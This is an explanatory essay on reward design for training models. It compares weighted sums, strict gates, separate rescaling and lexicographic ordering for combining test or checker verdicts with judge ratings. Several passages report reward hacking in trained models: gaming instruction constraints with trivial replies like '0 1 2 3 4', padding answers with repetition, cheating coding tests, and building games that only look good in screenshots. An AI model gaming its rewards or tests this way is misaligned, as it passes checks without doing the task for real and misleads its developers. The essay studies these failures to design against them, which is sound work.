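How closely a blind grader's scores track the verdict depends on what the grader was trained to do. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, studied a reward model (a model trained to score answers numerically) that didn't see a maths checker's results. It had been trained on checked maths answers to predict correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, it scored the right one higher 79% of the time on average, and 92% for the median problem. In about a seventh of the groups of answers, it did little better than chance. The scores of a judge asked about readability should track the verdict less closely, but probably still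 to some extent.

### Four scoring rules

The next table adds answer C, the version of `median` that calls the library. It passes and has a quality of 0.9. Each cell shows the score from a blind judge with no leakage, then the score from the informed judge with k = 0.4:

| Scoring rule | A (passes) | B (fails) | C (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.38 | 0.93 → 0.96 |
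| Judge's rating alone, w = 0 | 0.30 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.54 | 0.90 → 0.94 |
| Strict gate | 0.30 → 0.58 | 0 → 0 | 0.90 → 0.94 |
| Ratings rescaled separately among passes and failures | 0.95 → 0.95 | −0.05 → −0.05 | 1.05 → 1.05 |

Lowering w is the obvious way to make room for the hidden weight. To restore an intended weight w, the evaluator would have to set it at

w′ = (w − k) / (1 − k)

With an intended weight of 0.7 and a leak of 0.4, w′ is 0.5. With an intended weight of 0.3, w′ is negative, so no nonnegative weight will work. In the second row, the informed judge ranks A above B even at w = 0. This remedy works only if the leak is smaller than the intended weight, and it requires estimating k with an experiment that varies only the verdict.

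Raising w solves a different problem by making every pass beat every failure. This happens when the verdict is all-or-nothing and w is above 0.5, because the rating can add at most 1 − w. The sum then ranks answers by correctness first, and by quality only among answers with the same verdict. A uniform leak can't change that ranking. The formula used at the start, with 0.7 on the tests, has this property when "tests" means the verdict. The leak reversed A and B there only because the formula counted the share of tests passed, which gave B 0.8 of the credit for correctness.

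### What a gate fixes and what it misses

A strict gate multiplies the rating by the verdict:

S = C × J

Failing answers get nothing, however the judge rates them. Every passing answer has C = 1, so its rating is (1 − k)q + k. The leak raises these ratings and narrows the gaps between them, but keeps their order. Answers A and C move from 0.30 and 0.90 to 0.58 and 0.94, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36. If the judge's ratings also vary at random, a smaller gap makes it easier to rank two passing answers in the wrong order.

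The ranking of passing answers is reliable only if the leak is the same for all of them. A judge might rely on the verdict more when the code is hard to follow. Suppose one passing answer has a quality of 0.5 and a leak of 0.5, while a clearer one has a quality of 0.6 and a leak of 0.2. The judge rates them 0.75 and 0.68, which reverses their order, and the gate doesn't correct this.

The squeeze also matters in reinforcement learning, where a common method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Take a group with A, C and two failing answers. With blind ratings, C gets an advantage of 1.63 and A gets zero, so training doesn't encourage A. With leaked ratings, C gets 1.40 and A gets 0.50. Both sets of ratings rank the answers correctly, but training on the leaked ones encourages the model to write clumsy code as long as it passes.

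A large reward gap between passes and failures can have a similar effect without any leak. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to improve analogue circuits, reports that the difference between valid and failed designs can account for most of the variation in reward and shrink the differences among valid ones. It therefore normalises validity and performance separately.

A gate also accepts the program's result when it is wrong. If the `median` task had only its first four tests, B would pass, and a strict gate would give it 0.90 with a blind judge or 0.94 with the informed one. The judge can still cancel a false pass by rating the answer zero, because the gate multiplies the rating by the test result. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a second grader, a model that tries to tell the trained model's answers from human ones. Multiplying its score by the test result instead of adding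 the two made little difference on bug fixing, but a large difference on a coding task where the model could easily cheat the tests. With addition, the cheating answers still earned points for passing, whereas with multiplication their reward fell to zero once the second grader recognised them. A leaking judge couldn't cancel a false pass this way, because with k at 0.4 it can't rate any passing answer below 0.4, however bad the code.

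False failures are just as much of a problem. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to maths problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule. The checkers accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong answers, but they accepted only 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the right ones. A gate that used the strictest checker would reject about nine in ten of the correct answers, however highly the judge rated them.

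### Rescaling passes and failures separately

Tao and colleagues designed a method called HERO partly to deal with such failures. For each problem, it divides the model's answers into those the checker accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

accepted: 1 − β + 2β × (J − lowest J) / (highest J − lowest J)

rejected: −α + 2α × (J − lowest J) / (highest J − lowest J)

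A tiny constant prevents division by zero. With α and β at 0.05, accepted answers score between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. A good rating can raise an answer's score within its group's range, but a rejected answer always scores below an accepted one.

This rule cancels a uniform leak. The subtraction removes the k added to every accepted answer's rating, and the division removes the factor 1 − k. The same happens among the rejected answers, so the last row of the table doesn't change. The drawback is that the rule also stretches small differences. If the best and worst accepted answers differ by 0.01, perhaps only by chance, their rewards end up as far apart as those of A and C.

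HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. These are results for a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 maths problems whose answers a program can easily check:

| Reward used in training | Average of four easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |
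| HERO without the extra weight on some problems | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums hardly improved on the checker, while separate rescaling did much better with the same two graders. The comparison may be unfair to the sums, because the checker's result stops at 1 and the reward model's raw scores can exceed 30, so the outcome depends heavily on how the researchers scaled them. HERO's advantage was smaller with a weaker model. There, HERO averaged 40.1 on the easily checked benchmarks, against 37.6 for the checker alone, and did worse than the checker on HardVerify-Math (28.4 against 31.6).

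Most of HERO's benefit came from grading the answers that the checker rejected, which a strict gate ignores. In an ablation, grading only these answers and giving every accepted answer the same reward raised the HardVerify-Math score from 62.2 to 68.4. The checker presumably rejects some correct answers. Also, when it rejects every answer to a problem, a strict gate gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

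None of this tests leakage directly, because the reward model was not given the checker's results. Its scores also measured how likely an answer was to be correct, not how well it was written. Rating failing answers for readability would train the model to write readable failures, though only weakly, since the rating would change the reward by just 0.05 in either direction.

*PAPO* (2026) uses a similar rule for ratings of reasoning. It normalises the checker's result over all answers but the judge's ratings only over the correct ones, then adds the two. A uniform leak also cancels here, and the method does not need w because both parts have the same spread.

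### Gates in training rewards

Designers use gates in very different ways. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) trained models on problems that combine text and images. Its reward uses no language-model judge; instead, a program compares the result of each step with the steps of a reference solution. The reward gives 0.10 for the right format, 0.25 for a correct final answer and up to 0.86 for matching steps. The gate is that steps count only if the final answer is correct.

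A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.10, while a correct one earns between 0.35 and 1.21 if its format is right. The gate makes most of the reward conditional on correctness, though correctness itself isn't the largest part. Correctness also counts again in the step score, because the last step usually states the final answer. In a four-step solution, matching that step is worth about 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.25 for the answer itself. So correctness can be counted twice even if the judge never sees the verdict, because the two measurements overlap.

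The full training method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.4 points across three model sizes. The ablations removed two kinds of extra training data but never the gate, so they can't show how much the gate contributed.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show that answer quality can fall when only the program's result counts. Their programs check constraints such as a required number of words. When told to include exactly five numbers, one leading model replied with little more than "0 1 2 3 4", which passed. Across five smaller models, training on these checks alone raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied from 27% to 45%, but lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the models had passed both before and after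 training, a drop that pass/fail results cannot show.

One of their remedies pays a small bonus for quality:

reward = share of constraints satisfied + 0.1 if the share is above zero and the judge's score is above a threshold

The threshold is the judge's average score on the training data. The judge doesn't see the program's results, but it is prompted to grade how well the answer "conforms to the constraints", so the two grades overlap by design. Because the bonus is fixed, correctness can't change the reward by more than 0.1 through the judge's score. The gate is loose, since an answer that satisfies one constraint out of five can still earn the whole bonus.

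An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this reward, with a 30-billion-parameter judge, got a quality score of 5.43 and satisfied every constraint on 26.9% of prompts. The paper's preferred method replaces the judge with a check that the answer is about as probable, given the request alone, as the original model's own answers. The model trained this way got a quality score of 5.23 and satisfied every constraint on 29.8% of prompts. The quality comparison is biased toward the judge-based reward because the evaluation used the same prompt as the training judge.

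Another of their experiments shows that a gate doesn't stop the model from exploiting the quality measure itself. They gave a bonus for more probable text, again only to answers that satisfied at least one constraint. The model learned to repeat itself, and its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens while their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

*Learning What to Change* (2026) uses a gate and a weighted sum to score agents that edit a learner's files and records. An agent that causes a critical violation, such as damaging data it had to protect, gets zero reward, and the pipeline doesn't call the judge. Otherwise, program checks supply 70% of the reward and the judge 30%. The judge sees the saved files and the output of the agent's tools, but not the program's verdicts.

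*VeriGate* (2026), which scores individual steps of a solution, comes closest to testing deliberate double counting. One experiment added the final verdict to the score of every step. This worked less well than the paper's own design, which uses a gate to keep the two kinds of score separate. Because the experiment changed both the use of the verdict and the gate, the repeated verdict may not be the only cause.

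### Correctness first, then everything else

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, compared a weighted sum, a gate and a lexicographic order on one model with about 30 billion parameters. They wanted correct answers to competition maths problems, sound reasoning and brevity, in that order of priority. A program checked the final answer and measured the length. The judge scored the reasoning for correctness, checking, clarity and efficiency. They told the judge in its prompt that it did not know the official answer and should not score whether the final number matched.

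The researchers first trained specialist models, one for reasoning and another for brevity. Instead of computing a single reward, their lexicographic method finds the first objective on which each of the student's attempts falls short and trains the student to imitate the specialist for that objective. When an answer is wrong, the student is always trained to imitate the reasoning specialist, however long the answer is.

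| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| Weighted sum, 25 to 1 to 1 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gate: no reward unless the answer is correct | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Lexicographic order | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

With equal weights, the model learned to write short wrong answers, and the average answer length fell from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200. A weight of 25 on correctness prevented most of the damage but didn't improve accuracy, whereas the gate did improve it. The weighted sums normalised each kind of reward over all the answers before adding them. This balances the rewards' scales but doesn't separate passes from failures, as HERO does, so a wrong answer could still earn reward for being short.

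The difference in accuracy between the gate and the lexicographic order is small. Three runs of the lexicographic method ranged from 0.741 to 0.751, and the researchers ran the gate only once. The lexicographic method also benefited from separately trained specialists. But the order itself does matter. The student kept 95% of the reasoning specialist's gain in accuracy when the researchers used the order alone, and only 30% when they assigned specialists at random.

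A strict order can leave the objectives at the end of the list with too little training. In a version with five objectives, accuracy rose to 0.748, but the scores for checking and efficiency ended slightly below where they had started. A model that rarely passed the `median` tests would get almost no training in readability under this rule.

The judge's ratings were still correlated with correctness, although it didn't have the answers. For correct reasoning, the model trained with equal weights scored 0.605, the original model 0.755 and the five-objective model 0.805, in the same order as their accuracy. That is expected of an accurate judge, since sound reasoning usually leads to right answers. Correctness therefore counts more than once in any sum that includes this rating, even without leakage.

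### A gate that disagrees with people

People don't usually give a broken program exactly zero. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that write interactive web pages for teaching, and compares their training reward with human ratings of 128 pages. Judges assess each page's appearance and content, mostly from screenshots. An automated browser also operates the controls, and a page that doesn't respond gets zero, regardless of the judges' scores.

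The researchers first scored the pages with the judges alone, then added the gate, the browser's measurements and checks on smaller screens. Agreement with people's rankings of the pages hardly changed (from 0.741 to 0.749, where 1 is perfect), but the linear correlation with people's scores fell from 0.715 to 0.675. The researchers attribute most of that fall to 18 pages that the gate had set to zero. People had given 13 of them some credit.

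However, people also rated those 18 pages as nearly worthless, at an average of 0.32 out of 5. The reward scored the other pages higher than people did, averaging 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 where the human average was 0.25. A zero therefore differs more from the reward's other scores than from the human ratings of the same pages. Because the gate was added together with the other checks, its separate effect on either correlation is unknown.

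The researchers defend the zeros as a training measure because an earlier reward without the gate had taught the models to produce games that looked good in screenshots but didn't work. When they retrained a small model from the same starting point on the same data, with the gate and a permanent browser test added, it gained 5.8 points on games instead of losing 12.1. Those scores came from the new reward itself, but a rougher check by hand pointed the same way, with unusable pages falling from 6 of 24 to 3 of 30. A ranking meant to predict human opinion might reasonably give a broken page some credit for its text and layout, but doing so in a training reward would encourage the model to produce more broken pages.

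### If correctness ought to dominate

One could object that the leak in the first example improved the result. Most programmers would prefer A because B corrupts its caller's data, so the evaluator was wrong to give correctness a weight of only 0.3. The experiment by Jang and colleagues supports this view, since the weighted sum performed worst when correctness had no priority. Double counting isn't always a mistake in other scoring systems either. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that overlapping criteria distort the total and gives correlated ones less weight. But *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has models in several roles write criteria for one rubric, removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because something that several roles include independently may be important.

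The objection is right about the ranking, but it supports a larger w, not a leak. An evaluator who sets w to 0.58 and uses a judge with no leakage gets the same scores as the leaking judge, 0.706 for A and 0.378 for B, but has chosen the weight and can test it. The largest weight isn't always the best. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), performance on 120 questions about long documents peaked when the final answer and the use of evidence had equal weight.

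A leaked weight can also change without notice. The value of k may differ between versions of the judge and between kinds of task, so two leaderboards with the same formula could value correctness differently. Extra weight on the verdict also magnifies the program's mistakes. If an unfair test fails a sound answer, the answer loses 0.58 in the example instead of 0.30. No choice of w corrects the readability ratings themselves. Anyone who looked at those ratings separately would see 0.58 for A and 0.54 for B, and wrongly conclude that A, with variables called `l` and `t`, is more readable.
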